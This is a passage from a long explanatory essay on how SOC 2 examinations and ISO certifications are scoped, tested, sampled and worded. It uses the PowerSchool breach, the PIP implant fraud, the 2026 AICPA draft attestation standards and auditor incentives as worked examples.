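The SOC 2 auditor examined a list of named products. The portal served all of PowerSchool's products, and a company that draws the boundary around products can easily miss a shared tool. The reason PowerSchool left the portal out is not public. If the portal had been listed, the auditor would have had to judge whether a password was enough for remote staff who could reach children's records, and might well have objected.

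The ISO audit gives reason to doubt that. It apparently covered the portal, and the auditors found no nonconformities. PowerSchool's written policy required multi-factor authentication on "any system which supports MFA", and the company explained that the portal's original design did not support it. An auditor checking the portal against that policy could have concluded that it complied. It is not public whether the ISO auditors looked at the portal's log-ins at all.

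Someone used the same stolen log-in in the portal between August 16 and September 17, 2024, starting 47 days after the SOC 2 period ended, so even a SOC 2 examination that included the portal would not have covered this activity. PowerSchool's investigators could not tell whether this was the same intruder.

Customers also had a control of their own, because PowerSchool's support staff could enter a school board's record system only if the board allowed it. This access was off by default, but many boards had switched it to "always on". PowerSchool told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that boards without the "always on" setting were not affected. Many of the contracts required the boards' own users to use multi-factor authentication where it was available, but the boards do not appear to have required it of PowerSchool's staff.

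PowerSchool's SOC 2 report is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it listed the remote-support setting as a customer-side control or whether it carved out the support subcontractor. Most of the boards had relied on website statements that PowerSchool met the two standards, and they couldn't get the 2024 audit reports until the commissioner stepped in. After the breach, PowerSchool put the portal behind a private network that requires multi-factor authentication, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025).

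Most stories about breaches at certified companies have much less detail than this. *Data leaks*, by the certification body DQS, describes a supplier of recruitment software whose test account had a simple username and password. Outsiders got in through that account and, because of a second flaw, could reach every applicant's details. DQS notes that the supplier "was (and still is)" certified to ISO 27001, but that doesn't establish whether the certificate covered the test environment. *What the LastPass Breach Tells Us About Compliance in 2026*, by the compliance software seller ISMS.online, raises the same problem when it names the password manager LastPass and the DNA-testing firm 23andMe as companies that suffered breaches despite certification. Without the scope of each certificate, nobody can say whether the auditors missed something or never examined the systems involved.

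### Good and bad reasons for a narrow boundary

Many exclusions are harmless. If the payroll firm also runs a public website with articles about tax, adding it to the examination would raise the fee and give customers no information about their data. A customer who buys one product gains little from tests of another. Carving out a cloud host avoids duplicate audits, and if the host has its own report, the customer can read it. A company that has just bought another business may need a year to bring it up to standard. Leaving that business out until then is more honest than describing controls that don't exist yet.

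A client can also offer these reasons to hide a weakness. Zeltser writes that software companies have an incentive to leave their weakest processes outside the audit, and calls this a predictable result of letting the vendor define the boundary. The auditor has some power to object, because a system description must not omit or distort information that its readers need. But the client can often find a plausible reason for leaving a system out, and the auditor may not know the business well enough to dispute it.

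The client can reasonably leave a part out of the audit if nobody working in that part could read or change the customer's data, or stop the service. This is a better test than the client's motive. The tax website passes if it shares nothing with the payroll software, but PowerSchool's portal fails because anyone with the right log-in could reach the student records through it. Applied strictly, this test could extend the boundary to every administrator's laptop and every supplier's supplier. The client can reasonably stop at a supplier whose own report covers the path in question, provided the client says where it stopped.

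### The rules for describing the system

Management uses the AICPA's description criteria to write the system description, and the auditor uses them to judge it. The current set is the *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria*, posted in 2025 with guidance from 2022. It requires the client to describe the services and the parts of the system that provide them, the carved-out suppliers, the customer-side controls and any trust services criteria that don't apply. These requirements mostly concern what is inside the boundary, so a reader has to work out what is missing.

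The proposed update that CPA Practice Advisor reported is open for comment, and customers could ask for two additions. The first would require a client to list any excluded system from which someone can reach customer data, and explain why it left the system out. The second would require the client to state, for each control it assumes a supplier has in place, whether it has seen a report in which an auditor tested that control. Under these requirements, PowerSchool would have had to list its support portal, and the payroll firm would have had to disclose that it had no such report for the contractor's log-ins.

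## Testing whether the controls exist and work

Once the boundary is settled, the auditor assesses whether each control inside it would do its job if competent people carried it out as written. For a type 2 report, the auditor then tests whether they did so throughout the period.

Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow one item from start to finish. At the payroll firm, the auditor might trace a single software change from the engineer's request through review to the live system. One change is weak evidence that the other 1,999 were reviewed. But the auditor also questions people at each step, and may learn that engineers can skip the review in an emergency, which the written control doesn't mention.

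### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can ask people about a control, watch them perform it, read the records it leaves, or repeat it independently. The formal names are inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance, and a specimen report, Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), lists all four. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, ranks them in that order, from weakest to strongest, in PCAOB's *AS 2201*. That standard covers financial controls, but the ranking makes equal sense for security controls. Here is how each method would work on the payroll firm's quarterly access review:

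| Method | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the security lead how the review works | The lead may describe the procedure and not what happened in July |
| Observation | Watches a manager go through the list | People take more care when an auditor is watching |
| Inspection | Reads the list, the decisions and the removal records | A manager may have confirmed every name without reading it |
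| Re-performance | Compares the accounts with staff records and works out who should have lost access | The staff records may be out of date |

Under the PCAOB's standard, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. It is still useful because an engineer may mention a workaround that isn't recorded anywhere. Some controls leave few records, so the auditor has to combine inquiry with other methods.

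The ranking describes only what each method ordinarily proves, and the strength of the evidence also depends on where a record came from. A screenshot that the client prepared for the auditor is weaker evidence than a log that the auditor watched someone export from the live system.

Automated controls need fewer tests. If the payroll firm's software blocks any release without an approval, the auditor can try an unapproved release in a test copy and see whether the software stops it. One attempt may be enough if the setting stayed the same all year, so the auditor also has to find out who could switch the block off and check the logs for signs that anyone did.

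The PCAOB expects more evidence for riskier controls, and it tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that clients can't predict them. If the payroll firm's auditor always examined the March and September access reviews, the firm could do those two carefully and rush the others.

### What a sample can miss

If a control fails a share *p* of the time and the auditor picks *n* items at random, each item passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of the payroll firm's changes lack an approval, the chance that a sample of 25 shows no failures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

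| Share of changes without approval | Number among 2,000 | Chance that 25 items show no failure | Chance that 60 items show no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 100 | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 200 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 400 | 0.4% | Almost zero |

The auditor can use the same formula to calculate how high the failure rate could still be after a clean result. If all 25 changes have approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 11%, which for this firm would allow some 225 unapproved changes. The auditor would need 59 clean items to lower that limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

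This may be good enough for routine failures. Most unapproved changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake, are probably harmless, and the customer mainly wants to know whether engineers usually follow the procedure. The PCAOB's standard also allows an auditor to call a control effective despite some deviations, because controls don't give absolute assurance.

Sampling is unlikely to find one dangerous change. Suppose an engineer adds a change that copies customers' bank details to an outside computer. A sample of 25 out of 2,000 changes would include it only 1.25% of the time. If the engineer made one such change every year, ten annual audits would have about a 12% chance of picking at least one of them. For a 95% chance in a single year, the auditor would have to examine 1,900 changes. Even then, an auditor who only checks for an approval would pass the change if the engineer's colleague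 had carelessly approved it.

The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor draws at random from a complete list. If the client's list leaves out emergency releases, no sample from it will contain one. The auditor should compare the list with an independent source, such as the release software's log. The auditor should also spread the sample over the whole period, because 25 changes from June don't show whether the control worked in other months.

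Auditors can improve their odds of finding a serious failure by also testing items they have reason to suspect. At the payroll firm, these might be all the emergency releases and every change that the same person wrote and approved. These items don't help to estimate the overall failure rate because they aren't typical.

### Evidence that software collects

Software can also check all 2,000 changes. Many companies now use compliance platforms, which connect to their systems, collect records and settings, and compare them with a list of controls. If 1% of changes lacked approval, a platform that matches every release with its approval would find all 20, while a sample of 25 would usually include none of them. A platform that checks settings daily could reveal that someone switched off the release block for a week in May.

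These gains depend on which systems are connected to the platform. If the payroll firm keeps its code in two places and connects only one, the platform may report that 100% of changes have approvals while half the engineers release changes without any. It may confirm that employees use multi-factor authentication for email but never check whether they use it for the support console. The client usually sets up the connections, so it can leave out a problematic system by mistake or on purpose.

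AAFCPAs' *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* similarly argues that platforms speed up preparation and keep evidence in order, but "they do not verify whether the picture is accurate". It wants auditors to trace controls back to the source systems and check that the evidence covers the systems in scope. The firm sells SOC examinations, so it has an interest in arguing that software can't replace auditors, but its argument is sound. An auditor who only reads the dashboard is relying on the client's own account, and the dashboard may contain results that somebody wrote before any test, as in the allegations against the compliance company Delve.

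A full check also finds only the problems it tests for. The platform can find every change that lacks an approval, but the engineer's change to steal bank details would pass if someone had approved it.

### How an ISO audit proceeds

ISO auditors gather evidence in much the same way. The rules for certification bodies list interviews, observation and review of records, and allow other methods. The initial audit has two stages, which gives the client a chance to fix obvious gaps before the main visit.

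In stage 1, the auditors read the client's documents, look at its sites and legal obligations, and agree with it on the details of stage 2. They also tell the client about any concerns that could become nonconformities. For example, they might notice that the payroll firm's internal audits have never covered its support contractor. The firm can then carry out that internal audit before stage 2, and the certifier has to consider how long this will take when it schedules stage 2. If the gaps are serious, the certifier can postpone or cancel stage 2.

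In stage 2, the auditors must cover every requirement of the standard. They examine how the client runs its daily operations, whether it measures its performance against its own objectives, and whether its management system can keep it within the law. Surveillance audits in later years don't have to cover the whole system. They must always include some subjects, such as internal audits, complaints and the client's response to earlier nonconformities, but an auditor might not look at software changes every year.

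Audit time limits how much auditors can test. The International Accreditation Forum's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) sets rules for how long ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and workplace safety audits should take. The certifier starts with the number of people who work within the scope, counting part-time staff in proportion to their hours, and looks up the average number of eight-hour audit days in a table. It then adjusts that number for factors such as risk and complexity, but may not cut it by more than 30%. ISO 27001 certifiers use a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27006.

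Suppose the payroll firm wants an ISO 9001 certificate and the table gives nine days for its 200 staff:

| Audit | Usual rule | Time for the payroll firm |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit, both stages | Table, then adjustments | 9 days, or 6.5 after the largest cut |
| Surveillance, each year | About a third of the initial time | About 3 days |
| Recertification | About two-thirds of what a new initial audit would take | About 6 days |

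The auditors should normally spend at least 80% of this time on the audit itself and the rest on planning and writing the report. Two auditors working together use two audit days for each day on site, so they might be at the firm for less than a week.

Headcount is a reasonable starting point for a factory, where more workers usually mean more activities to check. It fits a software company less well, since the payroll firm could double the number of people whose bank details it holds without hiring anyone. The Forum's rules also allow a shorter audit when work is highly automated. Automated work is more consistent, which supports the rule, but a mistake in the payroll software could reach every customer on the same day. A certifier can add time for complex processes. To find out whether it did, a customer can ask the certified company for the calculation, which the certifier has to give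 that company.

### Major and minor nonconformities

When ISO auditors find an unmet requirement, they must record which requirement it is and describe the evidence. They may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement", which is a separate, milder category, or suggest its cause or solution. The client has to work those out, and the certifier then judges whether the client's answer is good enough.

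Under Standards Malaysia's edition of the rules, auditors could call a nonconformity major rather than minor if there is significant doubt that the client has effective control of its process. They could also do so if several minor nonconformities about the same requirement add up to a systemic failure.

Suppose 2 of the payroll firm's 25 sampled changes lack an approval. The auditor might record a minor nonconformity if the firm can explain both and its release block otherwise works. The finding would probably be major if the block had been off since spring and nobody had noticed. Extrapolating from the sample gives about 160 missing approvals among all 2,000 changes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 520, so the auditor also has to find out why the two approvals are missing.

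### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can also miss a failure that is neither rare nor hard to detect. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU law required a notified body, a private firm designated by a national government, to audit the quality system of any company making such implants. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. As in an ISO audit, the client chose and paid its auditor, which mostly examined how the client managed quality.

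PIP had declared that it used an approved medical gel, but it filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit. In those years it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the unapproved gel from the auditors.

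The fraud surfaced because of reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. Inspectors from the French medical devices regulator went to the factory in March 2010 and found evidence of the industrial silicone. The regulator took the implants off the market, and PIP went out of business. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

Cutting open a few randomly chosen implants and analyzing the gel would probably have exposed PIP years earlier. If half the implants in a warehouse contained the wrong gel, the chance that five random ones would all contain the right gel would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

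Auditors could also have checked the purchase records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, argued in court that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel each, which requires 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, the other 20 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. An auditor can make this comparison without a laboratory, and it works even if the company hides barrels before a visit.

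Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) summarizes the ruling of 16 February 2017, which found that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also found that notified bodies exist to protect the patients who use the devices, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later.

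French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to PIP's victims. The commercial court in Toulon held in 2013 that it was, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then reheard the case and found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

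The EU court's rule is weak because an auditor who has to act only on signs of trouble can avoid seeing any by not looking where they would appear. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has since changed the law by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

The general rules for ISO certification are still closer to the ones TÜV Rheinland worked under. The certifier and the client agree on audit dates in advance, although the certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. Advance notice helps ensure that the right staff are available, and it does little harm where the auditor relies on records the client can't alter. But it weakens any test that depends on what the auditor sees that day, so those tests need supporting evidence that the client can't change beforehand. At the payroll firm, the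 auditor could compare the client's list of support staff with the contractor's invoices.

### Looking for failures that nobody listed

PIP broke a known rule, but companies also have weaknesses that none of their controls mention, and testing the listed controls usually won't find them. A penetration tester instead starts from something an outside attacker would want, such as the company's salary data.

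The tester might log in to the payroll software as an employee of one customer, open a payslip and change a number in the web address. If the software then shows a payslip from another customer, the tester has found a serious flaw. The firm would still pass tests of its account reviews and change approvals if it had reviewed every account on time and approved every change, including the one that introduced the flaw.

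A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. The formula for random samples doesn't apply, because testers don't choose attacks at random from a list of every possible attack. The result depends on their skill, how long they had and what the client let them attack. PowerSchool's penetration test, for instance, left out the support portal that the intruder later used to get in. Testers who find no dangerous abilities in an AI model face the same difficulty in interpreting that result.

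SOC 2 doesn't require a penetration test. The AICPA mentions it in a point of focus as one way for a client to evaluate its controls, while PCI DSS requires one at least every year. If the payroll firm lists an annual penetration test as a control, its SOC 2 auditor will normally confirm that the test took place and that the firm dealt with the findings, but won't usually repeat the test. A customer should therefore ask for a summary of the penetration test, including what the testers were allowed to attack, how many days they had and which flaws have not been fixed.

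### The 2026 draft standards for examinations

The AICPA's revision of the attestation standards, which tell accountants how to carry out examinations, is separate from the new SOC 2 criteria. The Auditing Standards Board issued the main draft on February 26, 2026, and a second draft with matching changes to related standards on March 25. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* explains that when the attestation standards don't address a problem, accountants often borrow guidance from other standards, so different accountants can end up handling the same problem differently.

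The February draft matters most for SOC 2, because it rewrites the general rules for examinations. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, it would bring them closer to the rules for auditing financial statements in several ways:

- **Evidence:** The accountant would evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, including whether it is precise enough, and would obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete.
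- **Risk:** The accountant would assess more thoroughly where the subject matter could be wrong, including through fraud or violations of the law.
- **Other people's work:** The draft adds requirements for using the work of a specialist whom management has hired, or information that someone else has reported on.

At the payroll firm, the evidence rules would more clearly require the auditor to check that the list of 2,000 changes is complete before drawing a sample. The same requirement would apply to a compliance platform's output. The risk rules should make the auditor consider who could fake an approval or delete a release from the log. Good auditors already do this, so the draft would mostly affect auditors who don't. The AICPA's staff don't describe any new minimum sample size, so an auditor could presumably still examine 25 of the 2,000 changes.

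The US Government Accountability Office, which writes the standards for government audits, broadly supported these changes. In its letter of June 30, GAO (2026) agreed that the draft properly aligns the rules for examinations with those for financial audits. But it wanted the AICPA to plan when and how later changes to the financial audit rules would carry over, so that the two sets of rules would not diverge again.

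GAO's other comments are mostly about wording, but some have practical consequences. The draft would have accountants withdraw from certain engagements "when practicable", while the current text refers to what the law permits. GAO found the current wording clearer, especially for government work. It also pointed out that the phrase "maintains professional skepticism" lacks a "should" or a "must", so accountants may not know how binding it is, and this duty should be clear to an auditor facing a client like PIP.

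GAO was more critical of the new standard for reviews of sustainability information. A review is meant to give less assurance than an examination, and GAO thought the first draft required so much work that readers might think these reviews gave more assurance than reviews of other subjects. GAO had no specific concerns about the second draft.

The accounting firm Grant Thornton objected more broadly. Its *Comment* argues that the proposal is too prescriptive and could limit auditors' judgment, and that some changes don't appear to address any deficiency identified in practice or in peer reviews. The first complaint is weak for SOC 2, since auditors would keep wide discretion over what to test and how much. The second is fairer, and the AICPA could answer it by publishing examples of examinations that went wrong and showing which new requirement would have helped.

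The AICPA expects to adopt the standards in 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*. They would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. Until then, customers will have to ask to find out whether the auditor checked that the list of changes was complete.

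## Wording the result and reading it

After testing, a SOC 2 auditor condenses the results into an opinion a few sentences long, and an ISO certifier decides whether to issue a certificate. Many customers read only that opinion or certificate, so it matters what conclusions the wording supports.

### The four opinions

A type 2 opinion covers the system description, the design of the controls and their operation, and the auditor can object to one of these and accept the others. Moschella, in *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2*, gives an example of poor design: a company reviews its user accounts from a list that omits vendors' accounts because the query was written incorrectly. If the payroll firm made this mistake, its managers could carry out every quarterly review on time and never find the former contractor's account.

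An auditor who accepts all three parts gives an unmodified opinion, also called an unqualified or clean one. The other three opinions are all "modified":

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Example at the payroll firm |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | All parts hold, in all material respects | A few access reviews finished a day late |
| Qualified | The parts hold except for a stated problem | Many former employees kept access to payroll data for months, but other controls worked |
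| Adverse | The problems are too widespread for an exception | Controls over access, software changes and incidents all failed |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to form an opinion | The firm lost most of the year's records |

A "qualified" opinion is one with an exception attached, though newcomers can easily take the word as praise. The exception usually begins with "except for", and PCAOB's *AS 3105* uses the same words in its definition for financial audits. A customer needs to read what follows them. A problem with the visitor log at an office that holds no payroll data may not matter, but a problem with who can change employees' bank account numbers matters a great deal.

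A problem leads to an adverse opinion if it is both material and pervasive. For financial audits, *AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* defines pervasive effects to include those that spread beyond specific items and those that affect a substantial proportion of the whole. In a SOC 2 examination, a single weakness could be pervasive. If all the payroll firm's engineers shared an administrator password, the auditor couldn't trust the approval records either, because any engineer could have created them under a colleague's name.

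Auditors can also object to the description. *Can You “Fail” a SOC 2 Examination?* (Welsh, 2022) gives the example of a payroll company that does not describe how it takes in, processes or reports payroll data.

### Why a clean report can list exceptions

One of the opinion's two allowances for error is "reasonable assurance", which applies twice. The auditor obtains reasonable assurance about the controls, and in Moschella's sample opinion the controls provide only "reasonable assurance" that the company kept its commitments. The standards don't set a percentage for either. If both meant 95%, a customer could be only about 90% sure that the controls worked and that the company kept its commitments.

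The other allowance is the phrase "in all material respects". In an attestation, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended readers. According to Welsh, auditors consider how likely a failure is to cause harm and how serious that harm could be, how widespread the failures are, what failure rate they had decided to tolerate, and whether a clean opinion would mislead readers. They also consider the failures together, since several small ones can add up to a material one. After finding an exception, they may test more items to see whether the control works in general.

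Suppose the payroll firm promises to remove withdrawn access within one working day, and 1 of 25 removals took three days. If the log shows that nobody used the account in that time, the auditor will probably list the exception and still give a clean opinion. If the removal took six weeks and a former support worker logged in during that time, the auditor should be much more concerned, even though the failure rate is the same.

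The auditor makes this judgment once for all readers, but their needs differ. For example, a domestic violence shelter might use the payroll firm and need to keep its employees' home addresses secret. A single leaked address could be material to the shelter even if the auditor reasonably thought it immaterial to a typical customer.

Auditors commonly give clean opinions in reports that list exceptions. HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap* examined 103 type 2 reports from 37 accounting firms. Every opinion was clean, but 40% of the reports listed at least one exception, and those averaged 3.6 exceptions each. HITRUST sells a competing certification and doesn't explain how it chose the reports. Companies with bad reports may also be less willing to share them. Still, if nearly every report a buyer sees has a clean opinion, the opinion does little to help the buyer choose between suppliers. The exceptions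 may help more, but HITRUST notes that the report doesn't have to explain why the auditor considered them immaterial.

Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) argues that a "perfect" report, one without exceptions, is no better than a transparent one. Plante Moran is an accounting firm, and clients with exceptions to explain will welcome the argument, but it is right. A report may have no exceptions because the client wrote loose controls or the auditor tested very little.

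### What each document supports

ISO certification has no equivalent of a qualified opinion. A company with several minor nonconformities gets the same certificate as a company with none, provided the certifier accepts its plans to correct them. The audit report would show the difference, but it normally stays private. An outsider can check the scope and dates on the certificate, and the certifier must tell anyone who asks whether it is still valid.

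| Document | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 type 1 report, clean | The design of the controls suited the client's commitments on one date | Whether anyone carried out the controls over time |
| SOC 2 type 2 report, clean | The controls also worked well enough throughout the period | Whether they still work, and whether the commitments are strict enough for this reader |
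| ISO 27001 certificate | Within the stated scope, the certifier found that the organization manages security as the standard requires | Which controls it uses, and what the auditors found wrong |

Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate measures the remaining risk, which is how likely and how severe harm could be with the controls in place. The payroll firm could have a clean report and a valid certificate whether the chance that a thief copies its data next year is 1% or 10%. The auditor checks the firm against requirements and commitments, and doesn't estimate how often attackers will try or succeed. An ISO 27001 client does rate its own remaining risks, but it uses a scale it chose, and the ratings don't appear on the certificate.

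Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. The auditor must be equally sure in both, but the comparison can mislead. A company with a clean financial audit may be losing money, and its accounts will show how much, whereas a SOC 2 report has no comparable figure for risk.

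### What buyers infer from a badge

Accounting researchers use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what an auditor means to convey and what the public believes. In SOC 2, the gap often begins with a badge on the supplier's website. Pawlicki objects to giving every examined company the same badge, because it implies that they all did the same things. The Ontario school boards that relied on PowerSchool's website statements had little evidence beyond a badge.

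A company with a clean report may not require multi-factor authentication everywhere it matters. In HITRUST's sample, 77% of the reports listed a control requiring it for remote access, but only 30% listed one for privileged accounts, which have extra powers over a system. None listed a control for keeping backups offline or in a form that nobody can alter, which helps a company recover from ransomware. Some of the companies may do these things without listing them, but a buyer can't confirm that from the report.

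The best experimental evidence concerns another kind of report, a company's disclosure about its water management. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) asked experienced auditors and MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, how much they trusted the disclosure. Some participants learned that an auditor had given reasonable assurance, and others that the auditor had given only limited assurance, which requires much less work. The students trusted the disclosure less with limited assurance, but still more than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the two groups trusted it about equally. If audits of AI developers are graded by level of assurance, as some have proposed, readers may likewise trust the lower grades too much.

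Bhaskar and colleagues measured whether people believed the information, not what they inferred from it, so their result may be less encouraging for SOC 2 examinations, which give reasonable assurance, than it seems. A buyer could correctly believe every sentence in a SOC 2 report and still wrongly conclude that the supplier is safe.

Evidence on how people read SOC 2 reports is weaker. Moschella writes that readers generally skip to the opinion, and NCC Group's *Is a SOC 2 report enough to assess a third party* says many organizations don't read past the first page. Both are practitioners' impressions, and neither gives counts. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) reports interviews about how universities buy educational software, in which one participant said the security team didn't have the staff to check every statement from every vendor. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a Danish study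 of how small software companies demonstrate their security, says an audit report is useful only if the recipient knows enough about the subject.

Time is a large part of the problem. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026*, a survey of 1,465 people who work on supplier risk, found that 63% of organizations spend more than 40 hours assessing one supplier. At 40 hours each, assessing 200 suppliers would take 8,000 hours, about a year's work for four people. It also found that 53% of organizations considered their assessments effective, while 51% didn't measure their effectiveness. ProcessUnity sells software for this work, and these figures cover supplier assessments in general.

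A buyer with few staff can reasonably accept a badge from a low-risk supplier, such as the company that prints its posters. It should save its time for reading the full audit reports of suppliers that could expose sensitive data or stop its business.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

The first four steps take little time and can show that the rest of the report is irrelevant.

1. **Issuer:** Find the accounting firm that signed the opinion, and note which of the four opinions it gave. Check the firm's license and look up its peer review in the AICPA's database. The company that supplied the compliance software is not the auditor.
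2. **Scope:** Compare the service named in the opinion with the one in the contract. Check that the categories cover the failures that would hurt you, such as late or incorrect payments.
3. **Period:** Check whether the report is type 1 or type 2, when the period ended, and whether it follows directly from the previous one.
4. **Carve-outs:** List the suppliers whose controls the auditor didn't test, and ask for their reports. Also check that your own company does what the supplier assumes its customers do.
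5. **Control wording:** Pick the five or ten controls that matter most to you. Each should specify who does what, and how often. If an important control is missing, ask the supplier whether it exists.
6. **Test methods:** Look at what the auditor did to test each of those controls. Asking an employee is not enough. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) also warns against the "test of one". For example, a single security alert proves that the software produces alerts, but not that anyone dealt with them all year.
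7. **Exceptions:** For each one, find out how many items failed, out of how many, and whether the failure could have affected your data. Look for several exceptions with the same cause.
8. **Management's replies:** A good reply gives the cause, the consequences, the correction and its date. The auditor usually doesn't test these replies, so ask for evidence of any correction that matters to you.

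AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) explains that the AICPA sets no fixed format for the system description, so some of this information may be in different places in different reports. A buyer with several reports from one auditor should compare them. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says that the AICPA tells peer reviewers to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across clients, because they suggest that the auditor didn't consider each client's own risks.

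With an ISO certificate, a reader can complete only the first three steps, and should also check that the certification body is accredited.

### Three warning signs in an invented extract

Suppose a customer receives the payroll firm's type 2 report for 2027. The opinion is clean, and the first four steps raise no concerns. The customer then turns to the controls that matter most to it. This extract is invented:

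| Control | Auditor's test | Result | Management's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management periodically reviews access to payroll data and removes access that is no longer appropriate. | Inspected the record of the December 2027 review. | No exceptions noted. | None |
| Support staff use multi-factor authentication to log in to the support console. | Asked the IT manager whether support staff use it. | No exceptions noted. | None |
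| The release software blocks any change that a second engineer has not approved. | Inspected approval records for 25 changes. | 2 of 25 changes had no approval. | "Management has reminded engineers of the approval policy." |

The first warning sign is the word "periodically". The auditor inspected one review, which may have been the only one all year. The customer should ask for the dates of the last four reviews.

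The second is that the auditor tested the console log-in only by asking about it. The IT manager may have described the policy without knowing whether the console enforces it. The customer should ask the firm to show that the console rejects a log-in that uses only a password.

The third is a reply that doesn't fit the failure. If the software blocked unapproved changes, a forgetful engineer couldn't have released one. Someone must have switched off the block or found a way around it, or the block never worked as described, and a reminder wouldn't fix any of these problems. The customer should ask what the two changes did, how they got past the block, and whether the firm has checked the other 1,975 changes against the release log.

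The clean opinion could still be justified, for instance if the auditor learned that another engineer checks every release the next morning and found both changes harmless. If the firm can show this and has repaired the block, the customer can reasonably go ahead. If nobody at the firm knows how the changes got through, the customer should wait before handing over its employees' bank details.

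## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

The customer reading the payroll firm's 2027 report had to ask for a log-in test that the auditor could have done in a few minutes. An auditor has little to gain from looking harder when the client chooses and pays it. The payroll firm compares bids, agrees on a fee and can hire a different auditor next year, while the customer, who relies on the auditor's opinion, has no say in these decisions.

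### What strictness costs an auditor

Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the payroll firm and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. If a qualified opinion creates a 50% chance that the firm leaves, giving one costs the auditor $25,000 on average. If an overly generous opinion has a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 million for leniency to lose the auditor money on average. If the chance were 20%, a penalty of just over $125,000 would be enough.

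These figures are invented, and many accountants would give the honest opinion anyway, out of professional pride or fear of losing their license. But a client that wants a lenient auditor only has to find one, and that auditor can also charge less by spending less time on testing.

SOC 2 auditors already feel this pressure. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some sellers of compliance platforms promise reports within weeks and refer their customers to networks of accounting firms. Those firms then have a vendor to please as well as a client. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures". An auditor who accepts an unrealistic deadline, or a referral from a vendor that promises favorable results, may no longer count as independent. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that a critic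 alleged the platform Delve routed most of its customers to a few audit firms. Delve denies this.

The rules for ISO certifiers treat paying clients as a potential threat to impartiality, according to a paraphrase by the Italian accreditation body, Accredia (2020). The client still picks the certifier, but the rules limit some of the worst conflicts. If a company related to the certifier has advised a client on its management system, the usual safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that system (European Accreditation, *Question 33.1 Impartiality*). A salesperson who earns a commission only if the client passes can't take part in that client's certification.

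### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients lose the choice of auditor comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Under the rules, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, the average fee was about 24,000 rupees, or $480, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200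 to $300. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

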